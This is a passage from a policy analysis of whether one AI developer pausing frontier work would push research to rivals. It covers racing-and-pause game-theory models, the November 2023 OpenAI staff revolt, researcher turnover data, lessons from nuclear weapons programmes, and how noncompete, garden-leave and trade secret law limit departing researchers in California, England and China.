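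A temporary pause works much better in this model than one developer's restraint did in the first. When both countries race, the probability of global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months, moves its research compute to safety and then resumes, the probability falls to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. The leader starts ahead, learns how to build AI more safely during the pause, and has four times as much compute when it restarts, so it still finishes first.

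But Gan assumes here that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to make the other's safe. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, so I put little weight on the 29%. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. Under the more favourable assumption, a 24-month joint pause reduces the risk to 7%, whereas a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. However, joint pauses become harder to sustain as compute grows.

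### Rivals that respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can adjust their speed as they watch each other, which neither of the previous models allows. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. Safety improves at a steady speed g, which is less than 1. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety.

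The results depend on three numbers. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a proportional rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β, and the "effective hazard" expresses the danger of racing as a single constant rate. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace from a level start, because either would gain by racing.
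- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and a safe pace are possible equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from them alone.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In the middle case, the value of holding back depends on what the leader expects its rival to do. If the rival will also slow down after catching up, the leader can wait for it, and both then advance only as fast as safety does. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down for a rival that will never do the same earns 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing immediately.

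In the third case, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, because avoiding some danger to itself is worth more than the lead it gives up. A firm that thinks the danger is high enough can therefore hold back out of self-interest. Faster progress in safety lowers both limits and makes a safe pace easier to sustain. Secrecy makes that pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

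*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models permanent stops. It assumes that the danger comes only from developing more advanced technology, so existing products stay safe and profitable after a firm stops. Beyond a certain level of technology, each firm would rather stop if its rival does. If firms see each other's stops immediately, neither goes past that level. If one firm stops earlier, its rival may continue for some time because it has not yet reached the point where it would choose to stop.

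Slow or unreliable information can remove this restraint. If a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster happens. Faster detection can prevent this, but it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. If each firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, both race however great the danger. A company considering stopping alone would therefore want its rivals to be able to verify that it has stopped.

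*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race for human-level AI and finds that the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The winner gains so much by coming first that the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting. This is close to the first of the three cases above, except that greater danger never moves the players out of it.

### What the models assume and leave out

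The most important inputs are judgments. Gan (2026) acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the 18-month takeoff period, the 75% risk, the lead of four to eight months and the one-year catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, and that nobody has estimated them from data. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on research, then set κ so that this was their best choice. The three-developer model therefore cannot measure how strongly competition drives real companies. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

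The benefit of delay also depends on safety research being productive. Gan set the productivity of that research to match another AI Futures Project judgment, that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and neither one developer's restraint nor a common rule would help.

Neither of Gan's models represents staff or chips moving between developers, which is a more important omission for judging whether a lone stop moves work elsewhere. Giving the rivals more chips would change nothing in the first model. They use only 35% of their compute for research after the other developer holds back, and could use more without losing anything, because the model does not count revenue from customers. Real developers pay for compute and give up sales when they move it to research,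 so newly available chips and staff would probably lead them to do more.

The effect can be large, as the table shows for the developer that cuts its research to 0.06%. Only the 57% is Gan's own result. The other figures follow from the model's formulas if we assume how the two rivals respond. In the last row, the rivals split the research compute the first developer gave up and use all of it for research.

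| Rivals' research, as a share of their original compute | Leakage rate | Risk if each developer adds a third of the danger | Risk if only the fastest developers matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 35% | −60% | 57% | 71% |
| Stays at 50% | 0% | 61% | 75% |
| Rises to 75% | 100% | 66% | 79% |

Transfers make holding back less useful in both columns, but they can make it harmful only in the last column, where the risk rises above the original 75%. The rivals in the last row also finish about two months early, because developers in this model work separately and moving the same compute into fewer programmes makes each one faster. In the previous section's example, developers pooled their efforts, so 100% leakage left the date unchanged. However, this model leaves out diffusion, which would make a stop by the leader more effective because its rivals would have less to learn from it.

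In the two-country model, transfers would shorten the catch-up time. If recruits from the leader bring enough know-how to close a quarter of the gap immediately, the follower in the 12-month example catches up in about 10.3 months. If new staff and chips instead double the speed of the follower's own research, it catches up in about 8.2 months, and the leader can slow by no more than about 60% without eventually losing its lead.

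The follower benefits more in the second case because it has little left to learn from the leader near the end and must rely on its own research. How easily it could double its research speed depends on how much compute it already has. With square-root returns, doubling the speed through chips alone takes four times as much compute. In Gan's main example, the follower could do this by acquiring chips equal to about 5% of the leader's compute. If it already had a ninth of the leader's compute and used it as well as the leader did, it would need to add chips equal to a third of the leader's compute.

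## Researchers and teams that can leave

Unlike chips or model weights, researchers choose where they go, and they may resign if their employer stops developing AI. If enough of them threaten to resign together, they may be able to prevent the stop.

### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

That threat came closest to being tested after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023 and removed his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board. Brockman then quit. On Sunday Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied it with hardware, promised both men, and any employee who wanted to join them, jobs in a new research subsidiary. By the end of Monday, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors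 reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had helped dismiss Altman.

The other directors were still willing to test whether the staff would leave, but they backed down within days. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, attributes the outcome to the threatened exodus, which OpenAI could not withstand. The directors were also under pressure because investors were exploring legal action and some customers had started talking to rivals.

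The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman, and could probably have halted OpenAI's own research by letting everyone leave. It would have kept the weights and the code, with almost nobody to use them. But it could not have stopped the same people from resuming the work at Microsoft. Microsoft's offer to hire them was credible because it had the money and computing power to employ a whole frontier laboratory. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce also offered to match OpenAI salaries, but a researcher who accepted would have needed somewhere to train large models.

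The crisis is weaker evidence about pauses because the dispute was not about a pause. The directors barely explained why they dismissed Altman, and the staff were defending a popular chief executive. If a chief executive ordered a pause and published the reasons, many employees might support it. Those who signed the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" petition probably would, although they asked only for a joint slowdown.

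The move to Microsoft also never took place. Signing the letter carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and its purpose was to restore the old OpenAI, so probably fewer than 97% would have left. It is also unclear how much work would have moved with them. Jason Schloetzer, a corporate governance scholar whom Hetzner interviewed, thought that splitting up the team would slow innovation. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone might have prevented much of that slowdown.

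### What a team takes and what it leaves behind

Researchers who resign leave behind the weights, code, training data and compute, but they keep their judgement about which experiments are worth running and their memory of the ones that failed. Companies seldom publish their failures, so a recruit who knows that an idea does not work can save a rival time and compute.

Working relationships survive only if colleagues move together, which they often do. After John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two other researchers from AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure project, soon followed (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). David Silver, who left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, hired four former colleagues as "cofounders". Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat the best human players of a strategy game (Kahn,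 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

Nuclear weapons offer better historical evidence of how much such knowledge matters. For a study reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories and compared national bomb programmes. The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to copy the American plutonium bomb. The Soviets worked from documents without experienced people, while Britain had people with experience but few documents.

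The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the atomic bomb, but the Soviet team still took four years to build one, slightly longer than the original project. Its leader recalled having to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain took five years, although it had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. These scientists had to leave their written records there, so they compiled a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode, and they had to repeat experiments whose numerical results they had left behind.

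These times include producing the plutonium, a huge industrial task for which Britain had fewer resources, so the comparison can't show whether documents or people are worth more. It does suggest that having only one of them leaves a great deal to rediscover.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, did not have to produce its own plutonium or uranium. Its staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but few had designed a bomb before, and relations between the laboratories were poor. It opened in September 1952 and had its first successful test in March 1955, after two failures and a disappointing third attempt. It failed partly because it had decided not to copy Los Alamos's designs.

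MacKenzie and Spinardi also explain why a lack of tacit knowledge may matter less than these delays suggest. Scientists in later programmes knew that a bomb was possible and which methods had worked, so the Soviets did not need to pursue as many approaches at once. Related industries, such as nuclear power, can supply some of the skills, and a cruder design might need fewer of them. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than it had. AI companies likewise learn from a rival's release that a method works, without hiring anyone.

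The weapons programmes are more like a new AI company, or a country well behind the frontier, than like one frontier developer hiring from another. An established rival already has trained staff, working code and large clusters of chips, so its recruits have fewer gaps to fill. AI researchers can also learn faster by trial and error, because a team can run many small experiments in a week. A new weapons designer needed about five years to become useful, in a field where each full test was expensive and politically sensitive. A lack of tacit knowledge is therefore more likely to delay a rival at the frontier by months than by years.

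### How often researchers move

Researchers changed employers frequently in 2025 and 2026, though no long pause had prompted them to. In 2025 Meta was recruiting for its new Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers himself. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers, because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that employees were staying anyway. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

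In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team. A month later Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and Jumper announced his move the next day. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), interpreted these moves as a sign that top researchers were concentrating at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at Google's expense. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said it still had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*).

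Broader figures support both accounts. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports Zeki's finding that DeepMind was still hiring about two such people for each one who left, down from about twelve in 2023. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured retention and found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years. Nolan also gives the corresponding retention rates for OpenAI and DeepMind.

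| Developer | Hires for each leaver | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Recruits still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

Anthropic's ratio of 22 mostly reflects how fast it was hiring, since its two-year retention was only slightly better than DeepMind's. OpenAI's retention rate is equivalent to losing about 18% of recruits a year. Losses during a pause should be compared with this normal turnover. If OpenAI paused for six weeks and lost 2% of its recruits, that would be roughly normal, so none of it would count towards the leakage rate.

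Many of those who left would probably go straight to a frontier AI company. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Others founded companies. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop, and Google's parent company helped fund it, according to The Week's *Google* (2026).

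Moving the work to a new company is slower, even with plenty of money. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest first funding round ever, but still had to assemble a team. Thinking Machines Lab, co-founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year, one of whom reportedly returned to OpenAI. None of these companies had joined the ranks of the main US developers by late 2026.

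No systematic data seem to exist on how long a new team needs to catch up. Anthropic is the best-known success. Its founders left OpenAI in December 2020, and it released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023, on the day OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. This capable group knew OpenAI's methods at first hand but still needed more than two years to come close to OpenAI's models. It had to raise money and build its systems from scratch, which the same people would not have had to do at an established rival.

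### Why a pause might drive people away

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post that cites the OpenAI crisis as a warning, explains why more staff might leave during a pause. A pause would stop the work of the people who make models more capable. They often have the highest status and longest connections in the company, so they could rally other staff against the decision. They also know the most that would be useful to a rival. A company that expects to lose them has a strong reason never to pause, and one that pauses anyway may strengthen the developers it was worried about. The post's author admits to knowing almost nothing about how the companies govern themselves, but the argument rests only on ordinary assumptions about what employees want.

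Company shares are one reason a pause can lead researchers to leave. In an invented example, a researcher stays at her company because staying will earn her shares worth $6 million over the next two years, while a rival offers her $5 million. A pause then lowers the expected value of her shares to $4 million, and the rival's offer rises to $5.5 million because the rival has one fewer competitor. She would now gain $1.5 million by leaving.

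Many researchers would also leave for reasons other than money. Researchers told Axios that they cared about access to compute, influence over what their company builds and freedom to choose their own technical approach. A pause could take away all three. Some also expect AI to automate much of their work, so they would see a year away from the frontier as an especially large loss.

Shazeer's earlier career shows that a researcher may leave over much less than a pause. Google continued its research throughout, but it would not release a chatbot he had built with a colleague, so he left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Google later paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back, and he stayed for less than two years.

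Even staff who remain may lose some of their skill. The United States voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that some senior staff left during that time, and that those who stayed came to trust their computer programs too much. A later test showed that the remaining staff had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. An AI developer could limit this problem by continuing small experiments, but then its pause would cover less of its research.

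### What might keep them

The simplest way to keep researchers is to pay them more. Closing the gap in the example above for 1,000 researchers would cost a company $1.5 billion, or 3% of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. Keeping most staff would therefore cost far less than keeping the chips idle. The exceptions are the few people whom rivals would pay hundreds of millions of dollars, and they may matter most.

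Unvested shares normally discourage resignations because employees forfeit them by leaving, but they work less well in a pause, which reduces their value. Readers of the forum post suggested paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value and buying back shares they already held. Curi notes that top researchers have negotiated favourable vesting schedules, so the people with the best outside offers may have the least to forfeit. Noncompetes can also delay a move where the law enforces them.

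The post also recommends that companies prepare by warning staff early, perhaps using internal betting markets on the chance of a pause, and by offering paid leave to those who are unhappy. One reader proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a project they would join if a pause began. Another pointed out that software companies reorganise often and that many jobs would hardly change, because the people who run the servers or clean the data can do the same for safety research. The hardest people to reassign would be the relatively few researchers who design new models.

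Some researchers might welcome a pause. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the turn from open-ended science towards commercial products had contributed to departures, along with rivals' money and low morale. A pause that gave these researchers time for long-term work could make a company more attractive to them. But DeepMind's loss of staff also worsened after it began delaying some papers by six months to keep its methods from competitors. The timing doesn't prove that the delays caused the departures, but if they contributed, a company that pauses and also stops publishing may lose people who know the methods it is trying to protect.

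Whether researchers stay through a pause could depend most on whether they believe in its purpose. Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits are joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission, and such recruits would presumably be the first to leave. Other researchers might leave if their company refused to slow down. In 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed the criticism. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first to keep their best researchers. The net effect of a pause on staffing therefore depends on which group is larger and which is harder to replace, and nobody has tested either.

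Even a company that kept all its researchers would hold back its rivals only temporarily. One critic of the forum post argued that frontier researchers are scarce mainly because few people have had access to large clusters of chips. If rivals give newcomers that access, tens of thousands of people could learn the work. This is a good argument against relying on retention for several years, but a weak one against a pause of a few months.

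### Whether AI reduces the dependence on people

AI systems now write much of the code that researchers used to write, so a company can lose more programmers before its work slows. Judgement about what to try is harder to replace. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that nuclear weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet were emphatic that these did not remove the need for human judgement. One designer tried to write a classified textbook containing everything a newcomer would need to know, but could not do it.

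The comparison with weapons programs is limited because an AI agent can run a real training experiment and learn from the result, while a weapons program could only simulate a test. Companies' behaviour suggests that they still need experienced people to direct such work. Lilian Weng, a Thinking Machines co-founder, reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on having AI systems improve their successors. High pay is weaker evidence of this need, since companies might also pay heavily for a short lead before automation makes most researchers unnecessary.

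Automation may also change what departing researchers can take with them. When AI agents run the experiments, the company's files can record every attempt, including failures that used to be kept mainly in researchers' memories. A researcher who resigns then takes a smaller share of the company's knowledge, although anyone who steals the files gets more of it. A rival with capable agents of its own may also need only one well-informed recruit to suggest a direction, instead of a whole team to carry out the work.

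If companies depend less on their researchers, a threat of mass resignation like the one that defeated OpenAI's board will be weaker, and directors will find it easier to order a stop. But employees who want a stop will also lose influence. In 2026 Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, and staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. They had this influence partly because the company would have struggled to replace them.

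## Noncompete and trade secret law

A company that pauses AI development may want to prevent departing researchers from doing the same work for a rival. The most direct legal tool is a noncompete, a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and California treats noncompetes as void. A company there has to rely mainly on trade secret law, which protects information but rarely stops anyone from changing jobs.

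### California's ban

Employers defend noncompetes as protection for confidential information and for what they spend on training. They are also easy to enforce, because an employer can prove that a researcher has joined a rival far more easily than it can prove what she told her new colleagues. But a noncompete often bars her from working for the employers who would pay most for her skills.

California settled this conflict in favour of employees in the nineteenth century. Under the California Legislature's *California Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024), a contract is void to the extent that it restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to make the exception for modest restrictions that employers had long hoped for. It voided a noncompete that Raymond Edwards, a tax manager in Los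 Angeles, had to accept to get his job at the accounting firm. The agreement barred him for 18 months after leaving from doing the same kind of work for clients he had recently served there, though he could work for anyone else.

The remaining exceptions to California's ban on noncompetes cover the sale or dissolution of a business, as Crowell & Moring's *California Supreme Court Leaves Intact Broad Prohibitions On Enforceability Of Non-compete Agreements* (2008) explains. An AI company that buys a start-up can therefore enforce noncompetes against the founders who sold it their shares, but not against engineers it hires in the ordinary way.

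Two statutes that took effect in January 2024 strengthened California's ban on noncompetes. The first wrote the Edwards ruling into section 16600, which now voids employee noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored", and made it unlawful to include a noncompete in an employee's contract. The second, section 16600.5, voids noncompetes regardless of where and when the employee signed them. An employer that tries to enforce one may have to pay the employee's damages and legal fees. A researcher who signs a noncompete in Boston or London and then takes a job in San Francisco can therefore ask a California court to disregard it, although a court elsewhere may still enforce it.

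### The rest of the United States

Most other states enforce noncompetes that are reasonable in length and area. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule that would have banned nearly all of them nationwide. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that August, before it took effect, ruling that Congress had not given the agency the power to make it. Under new leadership, the FTC voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals, and it removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026. It still brings cases against individual employers over noncompetes.

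The states have since moved in opposite directions. Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, passed a ban in March 2026 that will void existing and new noncompetes from 30 June 2027. The ban also covers terms that take money or benefits from people who join a competitor, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026). The firm counts four earlier state bans, in California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma, while the pay association WorldatWork also includes Montana and Wyoming.

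Florida strengthened noncompetes in 2025 with the CHOICE Act, which lets companies hold well-paid employees to restrictions of up to four years and directs courts to enforce them. Holland & Knight (2025) note that the act covers any company with its principal place of business in Florida, wherever its employees work. If a frontier developer moved its headquarters to Miami and kept its researchers in San Francisco, Florida and California law would conflict, and the result might depend on which state's court ruled first.

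Congress might still set a national rule. In September 2026, Representatives Scott Peters and Tom Kean reintroduced the Workforce Mobility Act, which would limit noncompetes with some exceptions. *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push* (McGreevy, 2026) describes a narrower bill that followed in October and would protect only employees who earn less than $100,000 a year. That limit would exclude almost all frontier researchers.

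### Britain and China

English courts presume that a noncompete is void, but they enforce it if the employer shows that it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than necessary. For senior staff, they often accept 6 to 12 months. British employers also use long notice periods. An employee who resigns remains employed and paid until the notice period ends, so she cannot work for a rival before then. The employer can tell her to stay at home during this time, an arrangement known as garden leave.

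Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was using six-month noncompetes for some staff working on its Gemini models and one-year noncompetes for some senior researchers. Google said it used them selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director then at Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind employees were contacting him in despair about how to escape their notice periods and noncompetes.

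The British government proposed in 2023 to cap noncompetes at three months, but did not legislate. The plan would not have limited paid notice periods, so employers could have lengthened those to make up for shorter noncompetes. The next government asked in a November 2025 paper for views on a cap, a full ban, and a ban for workers below a certain salary.

China allows noncompetes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The employer must pay the former employee every month during that period. If the contract sets no amount, courts generally apply 30% of the employee's earlier average wage, and an employee who goes unpaid for three months can ask to be released. A Chinese developer that paused could therefore keep its main researchers from joining competitors for much longer than a Californian one could, while paying them less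 than a third of their former wages.

| Place | Longest usual restriction on a senior researcher | Does the employer have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| California | None | – |
| Washington, from June 2027 | None | – |
| Florida | 4 years | Only during garden leave |
| England | About 6 to 12 months | Only during notice |
| China | 2 years | Yes |

### Evidence that the law affects mobility

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson made the best-known case that these differences matter in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). He compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, a technology district around Boston. Both had strong universities and military funding, but Silicon Valley had pulled far ahead by the 1990s. The usual explanation was its more open business culture, in which engineers changed jobs often and carried ideas with them. Gilson argued that the law had made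 this culture possible, because Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not. Each company would have preferred to keep its engineers, but the district gained when they moved.

Two regions can differ in many ways besides their laws, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested Gilson's explanation in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using survey data on college-educated men. They found that computer industry employees changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California, and about as often in other Californian clusters as in Silicon Valley, which fits the explanation. In other industries, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere. The law may therefore matter most where employees already have strong reasons to move.

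Michigan provides a better test because it changed its law. The state had banned noncompetes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislators passed an antitrust reform that repealed the ban along with other old statutes, apparently by accident. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to follow inventors who had worked in Michigan before the change. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. After adjusting for trends in the car industry, they found that mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to states that still did not enforce noncompetes. The fall was roughly twice as large among inventors who specialised in a narrow field.

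An 8% fall in job changes is much smaller than a pausing company would need. It is an average over all inventors, though, including those who never signed a noncompete, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Frontier researchers are also more like the specialists than the average inventor. But the study measured ordinary job changes, and a pause would give researchers much stronger reasons to leave. Some might move abroad or to another state to escape the restriction, as a later study by Marx, Singh and Fleming found that Michigan inventors did.

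Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) found that these workers' mobility then rose by 11% and the wages of new hires by 4%.

### Trade secrets and the xAI cases

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Source code, training data and unpublished training methods can all qualify. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue anyone who acquires, discloses or uses its secrets by improper means. An employee's general skill is not a trade secret, so much of the judgement that makes an experienced researcher useful to a rival is not protected.

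Some states let an employer sue before anyone has misused a secret. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court can keep a person out of a new job that she could not do without drawing on her old employer's secrets. The leading example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), in which a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred a PepsiCo manager from his new job at a competing drinks company for about five months. The manager had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete.

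California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. A state court reasoned in 2002 that the doctrine would in effect turn a confidentiality agreement into a noncompete, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also forbids judges to stop someone from taking a new job merely because of what that person knows.

Elon Musk's company xAI has tested these limits. In the summer of 2025, eight of its engineers and executives left in quick succession, nearly all for OpenAI. One engineer, Xuechen Li, had accepted an offer from OpenAI, and xAI alleged that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account. Li has denied wrongdoing.

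xAI sued Li first and quickly won a restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required him to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their employees, until xAI confirmed that he no longer held its files. Judge Rita Lin set the order to expire after five weeks unless she extended it. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li.

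Lin dismissed the separate suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but not what OpenAI did. Two of the employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they allegedly took files, but she did not think this showed that OpenAI had encouraged a theft. She also wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets" was not enough, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). If it were, any company could become liable by hiring someone who had improperly kept files from an earlier job.

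xAI's revised complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the complaint for good in June. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her view that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that such questions are not grounds to infer that OpenAI wanted confidential information. xAI's early victory over Li had also weakened the larger case, because he never started at OpenAI and so xAI could not argue that he had used its secrets there.

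Even a company with better evidence of theft would struggle to prove that a rival used what its recruit took. Outsiders cannot tell from a frontier model which methods went into it, and a rival's sudden improvement may come from its own research. Beck Reed Riden suggest that AI companies could borrow an argument from the self-driving car company WeRide. Its former chief executive founded a competitor that showed advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time, and the court granted an injunction in 2019. The argument would be harder to make against an established AI developer, because such a developer already has most of the necessary skills and releases new models every few months.

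### Agreements not to hire

A company that pauses development might instead ask its rivals not to recruit its staff. Each rival may decide on its own not to recruit them, but an agreement not to do so is usually illegal. Such an agreement holds down wages by reducing competition for workers, much as price fixing raises prices by reducing competition for customers. US courts treat it as illegal whatever its purpose, unless it is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project.

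In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to make unsolicited job offers to each other's employees. The companies settled and promised not to make such agreements for five years. Employees then sued on behalf of about 64,000 people. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million, and Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled for $415 million in 2015. The combined $435 million came to about $6,800 per employee before legal fees. The department has since warned that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes, and Britain's competition authority treats them as a form of cartel.

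Two laboratories probably could not defend an agreement of this kind in court by arguing that they wanted to make AI safer. Whether competition law would also prevent them from pausing development together is a separate question.

### The same pause in two cities

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco pauses its frontier work for a year, and 100 of its researchers resign on the first day. They can join a rival immediately. The laboratory can demand its files back and hold the researchers to their confidentiality agreements for as long as the information stays secret. If it can show that one of them took files, it may get an order like the one against Li, which could keep that person away from similar work for weeks or months. It has no claim against the rival unless the rival sought, received or used its secrets. To keep the others, it would have to outbid the rival or rely on shares that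 they would lose by leaving.

Now suppose the laboratory is in London and its contracts require six months' notice. An English court will not force a researcher to work, but it can forbid her to join a rival during the notice period while the laboratory keeps paying her (garden leave). The laboratory could also sue a rival that knowingly persuaded her to break her contract. If she also has a noncompete, she might be kept from joining a rival for up to a year in total, since contracts commonly subtract garden leave from the noncompete period.

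The table shows how many months of work the 100 researchers could do for rivals before the pause ended. It assumes those in San Francisco take a month to change jobs and those in London start new jobs as soon as their restrictions end.

| Length of pause | San Francisco | London, 6 months' restriction | London, 12 months' restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 500 | 0 | 0 |
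| 12 months | 1,100 | 600 | 0 |
| 18 months | 1,700 | 1,200 | 600 |

For a pause of up to six months, ordinary British contracts could prevent nearly all staff from moving to rivals. They would also reduce the value of what researchers know, because if the leading companies are only a few months apart, rivals will already know most of the methods a researcher remembers by the time she arrives. Paid notice costs the laboratory little extra, because it would have paid the same people to stay.

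However, the London laboratory has to plan ahead, because it cannot impose longer notice on existing staff without their consent. It also needs a contract term that allows garden leave. The Court of Appeal held in *William Hill v Tucker* (1998) that, without one, some specialists have a right to do their work, so a pause that left them idle could itself break their contracts. Under a much older rule, an employer that wrongfully dismisses its staff can no longer enforce their noncompetes, so a laboratory that closed abruptly could lose most of its protection.

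A London researcher might also take a job in San Francisco and ask a Californian court to void her noncompete. An English court could still order her to comply, but the order would matter less if she had no property in England and did not plan to return. Her notice period is harder to escape, because she is still an employee until it ends and section 16600 mainly covers what people do after they leave.

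### What restrictions cost employees and the public

The FTC estimated in 2024 that its ban on noncompetes would have raised the average worker's earnings by $524 a year. Frontier researchers can bear such a loss more easily than most people, and those on garden leave keep their salaries. But they lose time working at the frontier, and a researcher who cannot leave has less power to bargain over what her employer does.

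Noncompetes restrict researchers whether or not their employer is careful about safety. A laboratory that refuses to slow down can use them to keep researchers who would rather work for one that has slowed down. If California allowed noncompetes, a company could pause with less fear of losing its staff, but employees would find it harder to push a reluctant company to pause.

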